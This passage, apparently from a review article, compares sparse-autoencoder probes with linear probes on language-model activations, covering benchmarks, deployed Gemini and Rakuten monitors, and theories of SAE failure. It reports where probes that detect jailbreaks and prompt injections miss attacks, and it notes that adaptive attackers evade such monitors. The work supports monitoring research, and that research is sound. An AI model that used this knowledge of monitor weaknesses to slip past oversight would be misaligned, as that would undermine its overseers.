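Tests on newer models show that the ranking of the two methods can reverse. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, collected 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, including jailbreaks, harmful requests, harmless text and prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material an AI agent will read. Fomin left out one dataset at a time, trained on the rest and tested on it. On Llama-3.1-8B, the linear probe's AUROC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset contributes training examples. It fell to 0.912 on the left-out datasets, where a classifier on SAE latents scored 0.838.

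The choice of layer does not explain that gap. The SAE used layer 27 and the linear probe used layer 31, but a linear probe at layer 27 was slightly more accurate than the one at layer 31. With a cut-off of 0.5, the SAE probe was more accurate on 9 of the 17 test sets (Fomin merged two of the original datasets), but its overall accuracy was lower, at 74.5% against 81.8% for the linear probe. About five of those seven points came from one large dataset of injections in emails, code and tables, on which the SAE probe was right 26% of the time and the linear probe 63%.

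The result was reversed on Gemma-3-27B, where the SAE probe used latents from Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind's newer collection of SAEs. Its accuracy was 76.2%, compared with 68.3% for the linear probe. The gap may be partly due to where the linear probe's threshold was set. The linear probe's AUROC on this model was 0.920, slightly higher than on Llama-3.1-8B, where its accuracy was more than 13 points higher, so it evidently ranked the prompts well but had a badly placed threshold. On Llama-3.3-70B the linear probe was again more accurate, at 83.0% against 81.2%. However, on one dataset of attacks on tool-using agents, the SAE probe detected every example, while a linear probe at the same layer detected 29%.

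Fomin also tested the assumption that latents leave less room for spurious cues, and found that they made it easier to tell which dataset a prompt came from. A classifier identified the dataset with 96.6% accuracy from latents and 86.4% from raw activations at the same layer. Of the 50 latents with the largest weights in the harm classifier on Llama-3.1-8B, 14 lost more than half of their weight when Fomin left out a particular dataset, which suggests that they were useful mainly for recognising that dataset. The count depends on the threshold chosen for lost weight.

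However, these shortcuts don't fully explain the gap. On Gemma-3-27B, 22 of the top 50 latents were shortcuts, more than on Llama-3.1-8B, but the SAE probe still did better. Removing the 14 shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B changed the AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points, because other latents made up for them. The original argument fails at an earlier step, because choosing latents that predict the label does not by itself favour latents that will predict it on other data.

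### What companies deploy

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google has deployed probes on raw activations in user-facing versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Some of the paper's probe designs add a small neural network or learn which tokens to weight, so not all of them are linear. The Japanese technology company Rakuten uses SAE probes to find personal information in messages to its AI agents.

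The main reason to use either kind of probe is that it needs little extra computation, because the model has already computed the activations. Kramár and colleagues also sent uncertain cases to a language model. These were less than 10% of prompts, and the combination missed fewer attacks than the language model alone. Probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones until the researchers changed how the probes combined tokens. Attackers who adapt to the monitor can still get past it.

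Rakuten's choice followed a test in which SAE probes generalised better. According to Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, SAE probes detected more of the personal information in real messages than probes on raw activations did, after both were trained only on synthetic data. Goodfire, an interpretability company, built the system with Rakuten, so it had an interest in the result. The classifiers judged each token separately, so max-pooling cannot explain the advantage. But they were ensembles of decision trees, and the two methods performed best with different types of ensemble, so this was not a comparison with a linear probe.

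Goodfire suggests several reasons for the difference from earlier studies, including a larger shift in the data, a smaller dictionary and Japanese text. On the synthetic data, the SAE probes did best on Japanese and mixed-language text but not on English alone. A small language model that Goodfire finetuned for the task did as well as the SAE probes at finding the exact boundaries of personal information, and better when partial matches counted.

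## Tests across many datasets and the dispute over fair comparison

The tests on harmful and deceptive text each covered a few concepts, and the better method changed with the dataset, the model and how the researchers combined tokens. A broader test can show whether the linear probe's advantage is typical. Kantamneni and colleagues ran one on 113 binary classification datasets and found no consistent benefit from SAE probes. Other researchers have since disputed whether the comparison was fair.

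### The 113 datasets

The tasks range from easy ones, such as recognising which programming language some code is written in, to hard ones, such as deciding whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page or whether one sentence logically follows from another. The main experiments used Gemma-2-9B and Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 or 1 million latents.

On the raw activations, the researchers trained five kinds of classifier: logistic regression, logistic regression on the directions along which the activations vary most, nearest neighbours, ensembles of decision trees and small neural networks. On the SAE latents they used only logistic regression, with the k latents that had the largest mean difference. For latent i this is

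Δᵢ = | (1/n₁) Σ₊ fᵢ(x) − (1/n₀) Σ₋ fᵢ(x) |

where the first sum runs over the n₁ positive training examples and the second over the n₀ negative ones.

This selection rule ignores how much a latent varies within each class. Suppose latent A averages 12 on positive texts and 10 on negative ones, with a standard deviation of 5, while latent B averages 2 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The rule ranks A higher because its difference is 2 instead of 1. But if the values are normally distributed, A's AUROC is only 0.61 and B's is 0.99. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) raise this objection in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* and add that, in Kantamneni and colleagues' own tests, putting latents on a common scale improved probes with fewer than 32 latents but was unnecessary for larger ones. The probes with k = 16 were therefore probably weaker than they could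 have been, while those with k = 128 were not much affected.

Preliminary tests already gave evidence against the argument for sparsity. On almost every dataset, the AUROC rose as the probe received more latents. SAEs with more active latents per token also produced better probes, while dictionary size hardly mattered. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore used the SAE with the most active latents at each dictionary size. They based this choice partly on test scores, a method that if anything favoured the SAEs.

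### The quiver of arrows

If the researchers had tried many SAE probes and reported the best test score, some probes would have won by luck. They instead used a procedure that they call the quiver of arrows. It imitates an analyst who has several methods available, picks the one with the best score on validation data and then applies it to the test set. The benefit of SAE probes is the difference

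gain = AUROC with SAE probes available − AUROC without them

where both scores come from the test set. For example, suppose that logistic regression scores 0.92 on the validation data and an SAE probe scores 0.93. The analyst chooses the SAE probe. If their test scores are 0.91 and 0.90, having the SAE probe available has cost the analyst 0.01. If the SAE probe had scored lower on the validation data, the analyst would have ignored it and the gain would be zero.

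With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Scores on the other 99 tasks didn't change, so the SAE probes must have done slightly worse on the 14, on average, than the methods they replaced. The procedure is a little unfair to SAE probes, because adding several of them makes it more likely that one will score well on the validation data by luck. However, the baselines also did better when the researchers compared test scores directly.

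Kantamneni and colleagues had not expected SAE probes to win with plentiful, clean data. They thought that a small set of meaningful latents would help when a dense probe is hard to train, so they made the task harder in four ways:

- **Scarce data:** they reduced the training set in steps from 1,024 examples to 2.
- **Class imbalance:** they varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%.
- **Label noise:** they flipped up to half of the training labels at random.
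- **Covariate shift:** they tested on eight datasets that differed systematically from the training data. Three were in another language, three had altered names or cartoon characters in place of historical figures, and two were harder versions of existing language tests.

SAE probes did not raise the average score in any of these conditions. The procedure chose them on up to 40 datasets, but with very little data this was mostly because several methods had perfect validation scores and the researchers broke ties in favour of SAE probes. For label noise and covariate shift, the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so the researchers compared logistic regression directly with a single SAE probe. The SAE probe did worse on average in both conditions.

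The results were similar on Llama-3.1-8B, with a different type of SAE from a different research group. SAE probes did clearly better on a few datasets but not overall. The researchers did not repeat the covariate shift tests on this model.

The scarce-data condition differs from what a safety monitor would face, because it reduces the number of positive and negative examples alike. A developer looking for rare misbehaviour might have three positive examples and thousands of negative ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested this situation on spam and dishonest answers, with up to ten positive examples. Training on all the available negatives, rather than equal numbers of positives and negatives, raised the AUROC of their five best probes by about 0.05 on average.

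### An English phrase and a noisy grammar test

Two of the datasets show in more detail how a latent and a linear probe can differ. In one, the "living room" task, the best latent worked well in English but poorly in French. Kantamneni and colleagues considered whether the SAE probe failed to generalise because it included irrelevant latents that happened to fit the English data, or because the relevant latent itself failed in French.

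They started with a probe on eight latents, had a language model rank the latents by how relevant their descriptions were, and removed the least relevant first. Cutting the probe from eight latents to one raised the AUROC on French by 0.024. On a task about whether a sentence answers a question, the same procedure raised the score on shifted data by 0.052. Both gains were much smaller than the drop caused by the shift, so irrelevant latents were not the main problem. The living-room latent did not fire on the French phrase, which supports the second explanation.

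However, the ranking was not very reliable. The latent that ranked last, described as responding to objects in scientific experiments, had the highest French score of the eight, at 0.65. Three of the others scored below 0.5. The French test set may contain a spurious cue that this latent responds to, or the latent's description may be wrong.

The other case concerns CoLA, a standard collection of English sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent from the largest dictionary fired on ungrammatical text and had an AUROC of 0.76. Many of its apparent mistakes looked like labelling errors. For example, it fired on "He will can go", which is labelled grammatical. The researchers asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote differed from the label on 25% of them. An earlier check with native speakers had found 13% disagreement, so some of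 the 25% may be mistakes by the language models.

The single latent, a probe on 128 latents and the linear probe all had about the same overall accuracy when scored against the majority vote. On the sentences where the vote contradicted the label, the latent did best and the linear probe worst. The latent therefore seems to track grammaticality better than a probe trained on faulty labels.

But the comparison favours any classifier that fits the labels loosely. On these sentences the right answer is always the opposite of the label, so a classifier that reproduced the labels perfectly would score 0% and a coin toss would score 50%. Since the overall accuracies were about equal, the latent must also have done worse than the linear probe on the remaining sentences. The result shows that the two methods make different mistakes, which can help an analyst find bad labels. The linear probe also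 helped with this. The sentences it most confidently marked as ungrammatical, despite their labels, included "Rub the cloth on the baby torn."

### Which tokens the baseline can use

The negative result conflicts with Anthropic's bioweapons study, in which SAE probes sometimes did slightly better. That study max-pooled the latents, whereas the main tests on the 113 datasets used only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with max-pooling on a random selection of datasets, using 128 latents. SAE probes beat the baseline on 19.6% of the datasets with max-pooled latents, compared with 2.2% with the last token alone.

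Anthropic had also max-pooled the raw activations for its baseline, but this works poorly. A stronger baseline is an attention probe, which learns two vectors, q and v, and computes

score = Σₜ αₜ (xₜ · v), where αₜ = exp(xₜ · q) / Σₛ exp(xₛ · q)

Here xₜ is the activation at token t. The vector q sets each token's weight, and v is used to detect the concept in the weighted tokens. The share of datasets on which SAE probes won fell to 8.7% when the analyst could choose between pooled and last-token versions of both methods.

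These percentages are based on few datasets. The researchers describe a sample of 60, but their detailed results list 46, and the three percentages correspond to 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. On 21 of the 46, the last-token linear probe scored at least 0.99, which left almost no room for an SAE probe to win. Win rates also don't show the size of the linear probe's advantage, which was consistent but small. When both methods used the last token, the better of the two SAEs tested was behind by an average of only about 0.015 across all 46 datasets and about 0.025 on the 25 harder ones.

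The benefit of pooling also varied by dataset. On hate speech, where an offensive phrase can occur anywhere in a message, the last-token linear probe had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.79 for a pooled SAE probe and 0.81 for the attention probe. On questions about everyday physics, the pooled SAE probe scored 0.79, well below the last-token linear probe at 0.89. The right answer to these questions depends on how the parts of the text fit together, and the model may not have computed this until the last token. The attention probe scored 0.90 because it can learn to give more weight to the relevant tokens.

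The comparison with the stronger baseline is also uneven, because the attention probe learns which tokens to use, while the SAE probes pooled them by a fixed rule. The test shows that probes can benefit from several tokens without SAE latents, but it does not show how well SAE latents would do with equally flexible pooling.

### A positive result from using every latent

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*. They studied jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic messages in several languages, using three Gemma 2 models. They summed each latent's values over all tokens, set the sum to 1 if it was above 1 and to 0 otherwise, and trained a logistic regression on the whole dictionary rather than on a few selected latents. The baselines were a linear probe on the last token and a classifier based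 on word counts.

The SAE classifier often beat both. In one comparison on toxic messages, its F1 score was 0.85 to 0.90 across different amounts of training data, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for the linear probe. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are positive with the share of positive texts that the classifier flags, and 1 is perfect. The SAE classifier's results varied more between languages and layers than the linear probe's. Training the SAE classifier on English instead of the target language lowered its F1 by 15% to 20%.

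Gallifant and colleagues also tested small sets of latents chosen by mean difference, the method used on the 113 datasets. These sets scored 0.75 to 0.80 in the same comparison, below the linear probe. A few selected latents did worse than a linear probe in both studies, but the results conflict on whether an SAE classifier beats a linear probe when it can use every latent and every token.

In reply, Kantamneni and colleagues point out that Gallifant and colleagues' linear probe saw only one token. They also tried converting activations to 0s and 1s in their own max-pooled SAE probes, which made the results worse. This is evidence that the conversion does not help in general, but it does not test the full method, because they did not sum over tokens or use the whole dictionary. Summing may also let the classifier use text length, since a longer text gives each latent more chances to pass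 the threshold.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, concludes that the two results need not contradict each other. The studies used different latents, classifiers, baselines and ways of combining tokens, so no single difference can explain the disagreement. An attention probe on Gallifant and colleagues' toxicity data would be a more direct test, because it would let both methods use every token.

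In another experiment, Gallifant and colleagues predicted whether the 9-billion-parameter chat model would answer a question correctly. Latents from the 2-billion-parameter model worked nearly as well as the larger model's own, and sometimes better, so a classifier can succeed at this task without information specific to the larger model. The classifiers may mostly have learned which questions are hard, so a higher score would not show that SAE latents represent the larger model's knowledge better.

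### One layer for every task

Using the same layer for every task may also put sparse probes at a disadvantage. Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B because the baselines did best there on average. A concept might be concentrated in a few latents at one layer and spread over many at another. When it is spread over many, a sparse probe has to leave out most of the weak signals that a dense probe can add up.

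The effect could be large for small probes. Suppose that at one layer a single latent separates the classes by 3 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of 0.98. At another layer, 100 independent latents each separate them by only 0.3. Combining n of these gives a separation of 0.3√n, so a probe that uses all 100 also reaches 3 standard deviations. A probe with 16 latents reaches only 1.2, for an AUROC of 0.80. A probe with 128 latents could include all 100, so the objection is weaker for the larger SAE probes, which also did not beat the baselines.

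A fairer procedure would include each method at several layers among the candidates and use the validation data to choose between them. Some evidence suggests this would not change the overall result much. Gallifant and colleagues found only slightly higher scores at middle layers than at early or late ones, and in Fomin's tests on harmful prompts, the choice of layer did not explain the gap on Llama-3.1-8B. But these are averages, and the choice of layer could still matter a good deal for particular concepts.

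### Whether newer SAEs have narrowed the gap

For a given model and layer, the linear probe's score does not depend on the SAE, so the gap can only narrow if SAE probes improve. Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether newer SAE designs produced better probes, using eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. They found a slight improvement, but it was not statistically significant.

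*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 200 SAEs of seven designs with each other on eight measures, including probes with one, two or five latents. Probe scores fell within a narrow range and did little to separate the designs. Matryoshka SAEs gave the best results in the usual range of sparsity. They learn nested dictionaries so that general concepts are less likely to break up into specific ones.

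All the SAEs scored much higher than probes on the same number of individual residual-stream coordinates, which reached 0.65. Beating this weak baseline shows that SAE latents are better units than raw coordinates, but not that they match a dense probe. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs with partly random, untrained components also came close to fully trained ones on such tests.

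The original SAEBench probing test used only five datasets, and its developers later added a version with all 113. Chanin (2026) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that this version was the most reliable of the measures tested. Repeated runs on one Gemma Scope SAE gave an average accuracy of 76.3% with one latent and 80.0% with five, and differences of less than a percentage point were meaningful. Similar versions of the same design were still difficult to tell apart.

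An SAE with an imperfect dictionary can also get high probe scores. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from known features. With 16 latents, probes for single features were more than 99% accurate for almost every SAE, but the average cosine similarity between the SAEs' decoder directions and the true features ranged from only 0.56 to 0.79.

Results from late 2026 on the 113 datasets show little progress. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports that an SAE on Gemma-2-2B reached 76.5% accuracy with one latent and 81.0% with five, at most one percentage point better than the older Gemma Scope SAE that Chanin tested at the same layer of the same model. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces a design that beat the alternatives on the original SAEBench probing test but had only a marginal advantage on the 113 datasets.

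Developers usually try to improve how well an SAE reconstructs activations at a given sparsity, but better reconstruction does not reliably produce better probes. Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, improved reconstruction by letting the SAE learn the shape of its activation function. They present their probing result only as a check that accuracy did not fall. Rescaling activations so that they vary equally in all directions has been found to improve sparse probes while making reconstruction worse.

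Standard reconstruction scores can also be misleading. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that in some models a single direction accounts for up to 99.9% of the variance in the activations, because a few coordinates take extremely large values. An SAE can get a nearly perfect score by reconstructing that direction well. On Qwen-2.5-7B, their SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance in all other directions unexplained. A linear probe on the raw activations can still use the information the SAE loses in those directions.

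## Why classifiers built on latents fall behind

SAE probes could do worse than linear probes for several reasons, and each one predicts that the gap will shrink under different conditions. After their negative result on harmful prompts, Smith and colleagues listed four possibilities:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few features, so even a perfect SAE would not isolate it in a few latents.
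- The concept may be simple, but the SAE may not have learned the relevant features cleanly.
- The dictionary may lack some of the relevant directions.
- The dictionary may represent misleading patterns as well as relevant ones, so a sparse probe has no reason to prefer the relevant ones.

Better training could fix unclean latents and missing directions. The problem would be more basic if a concept were too complex for latents to capture, because safety researchers want SAEs to find concepts like harmful intent.

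### What a nonlinear encoder can add

The encoder is nonlinear, so it can turn information that a linear probe can't read from the activation into a form that it can. Classifiers built on latents therefore don't have to fall behind. People often argue that the gap is inevitable because the encoder computes the latents from the activation, so the latents can't contain any information that the activation lacks. But this would follow only if a linear probe could use all the information in the activation, and it can't.

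The earlier example with two dimensions and three features shows how. A mention of a cat adds (1, 0), a happy tone adds (0.6, 0.8) and a question adds (0, 1). Suppose that each text has at most one of these features, but that its strength varies. An emphatic cat text has the activation (2, 0), an emphatic question (0, 2), a neutral text (0, 0) and an ordinary happy text (0.6, 0.8). The happy text is a weighted average of the other three:

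(0.6, 0.8) = 0.3 × (2, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 2) + 0.3 × (0, 0)

Its score on any linear probe is the same weighted average of their scores, so it cannot score higher than all three, and no linear probe can separate happy texts from the rest.

A TopK SAE that keeps only its largest value can separate the happy text from the emphatic cat text and the emphatic question. Suppose its three latents read along the three feature directions, with "happy" second. The happy text gives them values of 0.6, 1 and 0.8, so only the "happy" latent fires. The emphatic cat text gives 2, 1.2 and 0, and the emphatic question gives 0, 1.6 and 2, so the "happy" latent doesn't fire on either. A single ReLU or JumpReLU latent could not do this, because its value depends on one linear score, but a classifier on several of them could.

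SAE probes therefore don't have to lose. They lose when the encoder discards or scatters more useful information than it makes readable.

### Information lost in reconstruction

SAE training minimises total squared error, so it favours directions along which activations vary a lot. If a concept's direction accounts for 0.1% of the variance, an SAE that ignores it leaves only an extra 0.1% unexplained. A linear probe on the raw activation can still detect the concept by giving that direction a large weight, provided the noise along it is small.

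The best evidence for this explanation is DeepMind's test of linear probes on SAE reconstructions, in which the probes' AUROC fell by 0.048 on unfamiliar prompts. The drop also shows that the concept's complexity can't be the whole explanation. A probe on reconstructions doesn't have to select a few latents, so with a perfect SAE it would match the ordinary linear probe however complex the concept was.

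Better reconstruction does not reliably give better probes, which is evidence against overall reconstruction error as the main cause. On eight tasks, linear probes on the whole dictionary had a mean accuracy of 93.71% with Yin and colleagues' improved SAE and 93.69% with the SAE they started from. *ReSAE* (2026) reports better probes from SAEs that explain less of the variance. Its method removes the part of an activation that carries over from earlier layers and trains the SAE on the rest. On Gemma-2-9B, this raised the score of single-latent probes from 0.786 to 0.840 and that of five-latent probes from 0.865 to 0.901. Such small probes mostly measure how concentrated a concept is in a few latents, so an SAE could score higher on them while losing information elsewhere.

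A short derivation in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) explains why good reconstruction does not guarantee useful latents. Take a linear autoencoder whose decoder directions are the columns of a matrix W, all perpendicular and of length 1. Multiplying W by any rotation Q gives a new decoder W′ = WQ, and

W′W′ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ

so both autoencoders reconstruct every activation identically. Their individual latents can be very different. Suppose that one latent separates the classes by 3 standard deviations, for an AUROC of 0.98, and a second contains only noise of the same size. After a rotation by 45 degrees, each latent separates the classes by only 2.1 standard deviations, and the AUROC falls to 0.93. A probe on both latents still reaches 0.98. The sparsity penalty in a real SAE rules out most rotations, so the derivation does not show that SAEs scatter concepts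 in this way, only that good reconstruction does not prevent it.

### Absorption and splitting

The sparsity penalty can itself produce unclean latents. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) showed that this happens when one feature implies another. The word "short" always starts with S, so if an SAE has one latent for "short" and one for "starts with S", both should fire on that word. If the two directions have length 1 and are perpendicular, and both latents have the value 1, the sparsity penalty is 2λ. The SAE can reduce the penalty by adding the "starts with S" direction to the decoder of the "short" latent. That latent alone then reconstructs the activation perfectly, with a penalty of √2 λ, or about 1.4λ.

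For this to work, the "starts with S" latent must not fire on "short". Its encoder can do this by subtracting the "short" direction from the "starts with S" direction, which gives a value of 1 for other words that start with S and 0 for "short". Chanin and colleagues call this absorption. They reproduced it in an SAE with four latents, trained on artificial activations with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only together with a second, more general feature, the latent for the general feature stopped firing when both were present.

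The same pattern appears in Gemma-2-2B. In one SAE, latent 6510 seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with a linear probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of latent 6510's cosine. But it fired about five times as strongly as latent 6510 does, so it added a similar amount along the probe's direction. Setting latent 1085 to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter far more than zeroing any other latent did. This effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the probe's direction from latent 1085.

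"A is for Absorption" found that none of the Gemma Scope SAEs it tested matched a linear probe at identifying first letters. SAEs with few active latents tended to miss tokens that start with a given letter, while those with many tended to fire on tokens that don't. The paper found absorption in all of the several hundred language model SAEs it examined.

Splitting is easier for a sparse probe to handle than absorption. In one SAE, one latent represented lower-case L and another represented upper-case L. Adding the second latent to a probe recovers most of the concept. With absorption, the probe may need a separate latent for each exception, and an analyst who looks only at the main latent will not know the exceptions exist.

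A high absorption score can't show that the probe was right and the latent wrong, because Karvonen and colleagues treat a logistic regression probe as the ground truth and measure absorption only on words that it classifies correctly. The intervention on "short" is better evidence because it measures the effect on the model's answer.

Absorption could explain why the gap widens on unfamiliar data. Suppose that latents for particular drugs and weapons have absorbed parts of a general latent for danger. A sparse probe can include the specific latents that fire on its training prompts, but it gives no weight to a latent that first fires on a new kind of request. A linear probe can read the general direction from the raw activation in every case. This explanation is still a conjecture for harmful intent. If absorption were the main cause, probes built on SAEs with less absorption should perform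 much better. Smith and colleagues credit Matryoshka SAEs with substantial progress on absorption, yet these SAEs had only a small lead in Karvonen and colleagues' probing tests.

### Concepts spread over several dimensions

Some concepts may not correspond to a single direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B represents days of the week, years, temperatures and colours along smooth curves and surfaces, which they call manifolds. Moving an activation from one value towards the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, changed the model's output smoothly.

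Bhalla and colleagues found that each SAE latent tends to cover a short stretch of such a curve. An SAE could represent the curve more compactly, with a small set of latents that span the space it lies in and fire on every point. Among the latents for calendar years, some fired on the same final digit in every decade, and others indicated the decade. Reconstructing a curve well took many more latents than the space has dimensions, and many of the latents overlapped. The researchers call this dilution. It occurred on average across five types of SAE, all of which explained more than 85% of the variance in the activations.

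As a simplified example, suppose a model places the seven days of the week at equal distances around a circle with radius 1. A linear probe that reads along the direction halfway between Saturday and Sunday gives both days a score of 0.90. Friday and Monday score 0.22 and the other days score below zero, so the probe identifies weekends perfectly. If an SAE has one latent per day, a sparse probe needs two latents to do the same. A probe limited to one latent detects only Saturday or only Sunday, and its AUROC is 0.75. A sparse probe for "after 1950" might need dozens of latents.

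If this were the main cause of the gap, SAE probes should catch up once they have enough latents. They improve, but on the 113 datasets even probes with 128 latents did not overtake linear probes. Bhalla and colleagues measured reconstruction rather than classification, and their examples are concepts with a natural order or cycle. Harmful intent may not have this kind of structure.

### Artefacts of training

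A sparse autoencoder can waste latents on two artefacts that have little to do with content. One is the length of the activation. Most recent models rescale activations to a standard length before the next layer uses them, so direction matters much more than length. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, found that swapping the directions of two activations changed the model's output 219 times as much as swapping their lengths.

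An SAE encoder takes a dot product, which grows with the activation's length. If a latent's encoder vector has length 1, an activation of length 10 with a cosine of 0.5 to that vector scores 5, while an activation of length 100 with a cosine of 0.1 scores 10. A TopK SAE keeps only the highest-scoring latents, so latents that respond to long activations can displace latents that match the content better. The displaced latents rarely fire during training, so they learn little.

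Naihin and Stambler replaced the dot product with

‖x‖ᵃ cos(x, eᵢ)

plus a constant, where training chooses the exponent a. With a = 1 this is an ordinary encoder, and with a = 0 it ignores length. On Qwen3-8B, a single exponent for all latents settled at about 0.26. In a version with a separate exponent for each latent, none exceeded 0.5. That version raised the accuracy of single-latent probes from 0.667 to 0.813 across eight tasks, with equally good reconstruction. Most of the improvement came from latents that had no counterpart in the standard SAE. With five latents the advantage was still 9.4 percentage points. Sentiment was an exception, where the standard SAE was 3.5 points better.

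This is strong evidence that poor single-latent probes are partly due to the encoder's design. The comparison was between SAEs, so it doesn't show how much of the gap to a linear probe would remain. The standard SAE also reconstructed the longest quarter of activations at 9.5 times their true length, so the improvement may be smaller for SAEs without this problem.

The other artefact is massive activations, which can make one direction dominate the variance. Delisle and Tan found that in three models, an SAE with 64 active latents used about 63 of them to rebuild this direction on the affected tokens. When they removed the direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards, the error in the remaining directions fell by up to 34%.

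If massive activations caused the gap, this repair should have improved the probes too. But with 20 latents, average accuracy over four tasks changed by less than one percentage point in every model. The repair also made little difference in the two Gemma 2 models tested, and Gemma 2 models produced many of the negative results on SAE probes. Massive activations therefore probably explain little of the gap.

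### Wrong directions in the dictionary

The true features of a real model are unknown, so it is hard to tell whether an SAE has learned them badly. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* by building artificial activations from known features.

Features are linearly represented if the activation is a sum of their directions, each scaled by the feature's strength. They are linearly accessible if a linear probe can recover those strengths. In superposition, features can be linearly represented without being linearly accessible, as in the happy text example.

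Linear methods can need far more dimensions than nonlinear ones to recover the same features. Suppose a model has m = 1,000,000 features, of which at most k = 100 are active at once. Nonlinear methods that exploit this sparsity need on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions, or about 920. Linear methods need on the order of (k² / log k) log(m/k), or about 20,000. A typical activation with 4,096 dimensions is large enough for the nonlinear method but not for the linear one. These figures leave out constant factors. In the researchers' simulations, the constant for nonlinear recovery was about 2, which would raise 920 to about 1,840. The linear figure is for recovering all the features accurately, so a linear probe may still read a particular concept well.

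One such nonlinear method is sparse coding. For each activation x, it searches for the latent values h that minimise

½ ‖x − Dh‖² + λ (|h₁| + |h₂| + …)

where the columns of D are the dictionary directions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues used FISTA, an algorithm that improves h step by step over 100 or more rounds. An SAE encoder has to produce its answer in a single pass, using rules it learned from its training data. When features occur in new combinations, those rules may no longer work, while the search starts afresh for each activation.

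The researchers tested this by withholding some combinations of features from the training data. Classifiers had to detect whether feature 1 had a strength above 0.5. When feature 1 was active, the other active features came from the first half of the feature list in the training data and from the second half in the test data. A classifier that relied on the features that usually accompanied feature 1 in training would therefore fail on the test data. Similarly, a deception probe trained only on lies about money might fail on lies about health.

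Sparse coding with the true dictionary had an accuracy of about 0.97 on the withheld combinations, with anything from 50 to 10,000 features, so superposition doesn't make the task impossible. But linear probes often failed it. With 100 features in 47 dimensions, a linear probe scored 0.68, while sparse coding that had to learn its own dictionary scored 0.88. All the SAEs did worse than the linear probe, even with as many as 100,000 training examples.

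Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether the encoder or the dictionary caused the problem by keeping each SAE's dictionary and replacing its encoder with FISTA. This barely helped. The average correlation between true features and their best-matching latents stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4, compared with 0.75 to 0.95 for sparse coding with its own dictionary. The SAEs' decoder vectors had the right lengths but the wrong directions. TopK SAEs were an exception when there were 100 features, with an average cosine similarity of 0.93 between their decoder vectors and the true ones.

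With 5,000 features, neither SAEs nor sparse coding learned the right directions. This result may be weak evidence about real SAEs, because the tests with many features used only 5,000 training examples. With 10 features active at a time, each feature appeared in about 10 examples on average. Developers train real SAEs on hundreds of millions of tokens or more.

The researchers also ran all three methods on eight standard text classification tasks, with classifiers that could use every latent. The table shows mean accuracy.

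| Input to the classifier | Gemma-2-2B | Pythia-70M |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding with a learned dictionary | 95.79% | 92.38% |
| Raw activations (linear probe) | 95.62% | 92.21% |
| SAE latents | 94.63% | 92.21% |

On Gemma-2-2B, sparse coding beat the SAE on all eight tasks and the linear probe on six. Its lead over the linear probe was only 0.17 points, but this is enough to show that sparse latents learned without labels can at least match raw activations. Sparsity therefore doesn't make the SAE's deficit of about one point unavoidable. These tests don't show whether the dictionary or the encoder caused the deficit, since sparse coding changed both. They also included no withheld combinations, so the failure on new combinations has only been shown on artificial data.

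### Rare features and larger dictionaries

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic about SAEs. They assume that a model builds its activations from a fixed dictionary of features, with only a few active at once. If these features occur in sufficiently varied combinations, the dictionary is essentially unique. Any smaller dictionary that describes every activation exactly must use at least twice as many features for some activations.

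Their main result, the recovery principle, concerns SAEs that are too small to hold every feature. It says that such an SAE learns the most common features first. More exactly, a dictionary with m latents recovers feature i if

pᵢ ≥ C T(m)

where pᵢ is how often the feature is active, T(m) is the sum of these frequencies for all features beyond the m most common, and C is a constant. A larger dictionary lowers T(m) and so recovers rarer features.

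This makes precise the suggestion that the dictionary lacks relevant directions. A feature that matters for harmful requests may be too rare in ordinary text for the dictionary to include a latent for it. However, the theorem's guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the nth most common feature falls as 1/n², the theorem guarantees that a dictionary with a million latents will recover only on the order of a thousand features. Peng and colleagues found much better recovery in simulations.

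Tests of the theory used two text embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, and SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger SAE. This is evidence against the common view that features keep splitting as the SAE grows.

The theory also predicts that general features lost to splitting or absorption will return as an SAE gets more latents. Suppose a family of features consists of "pet", "dog" and "cat". With one latent for the family, the SAE learns a mixture that fires on all pets. With two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no latent fires on pets in general. With three, it can learn each feature separately.

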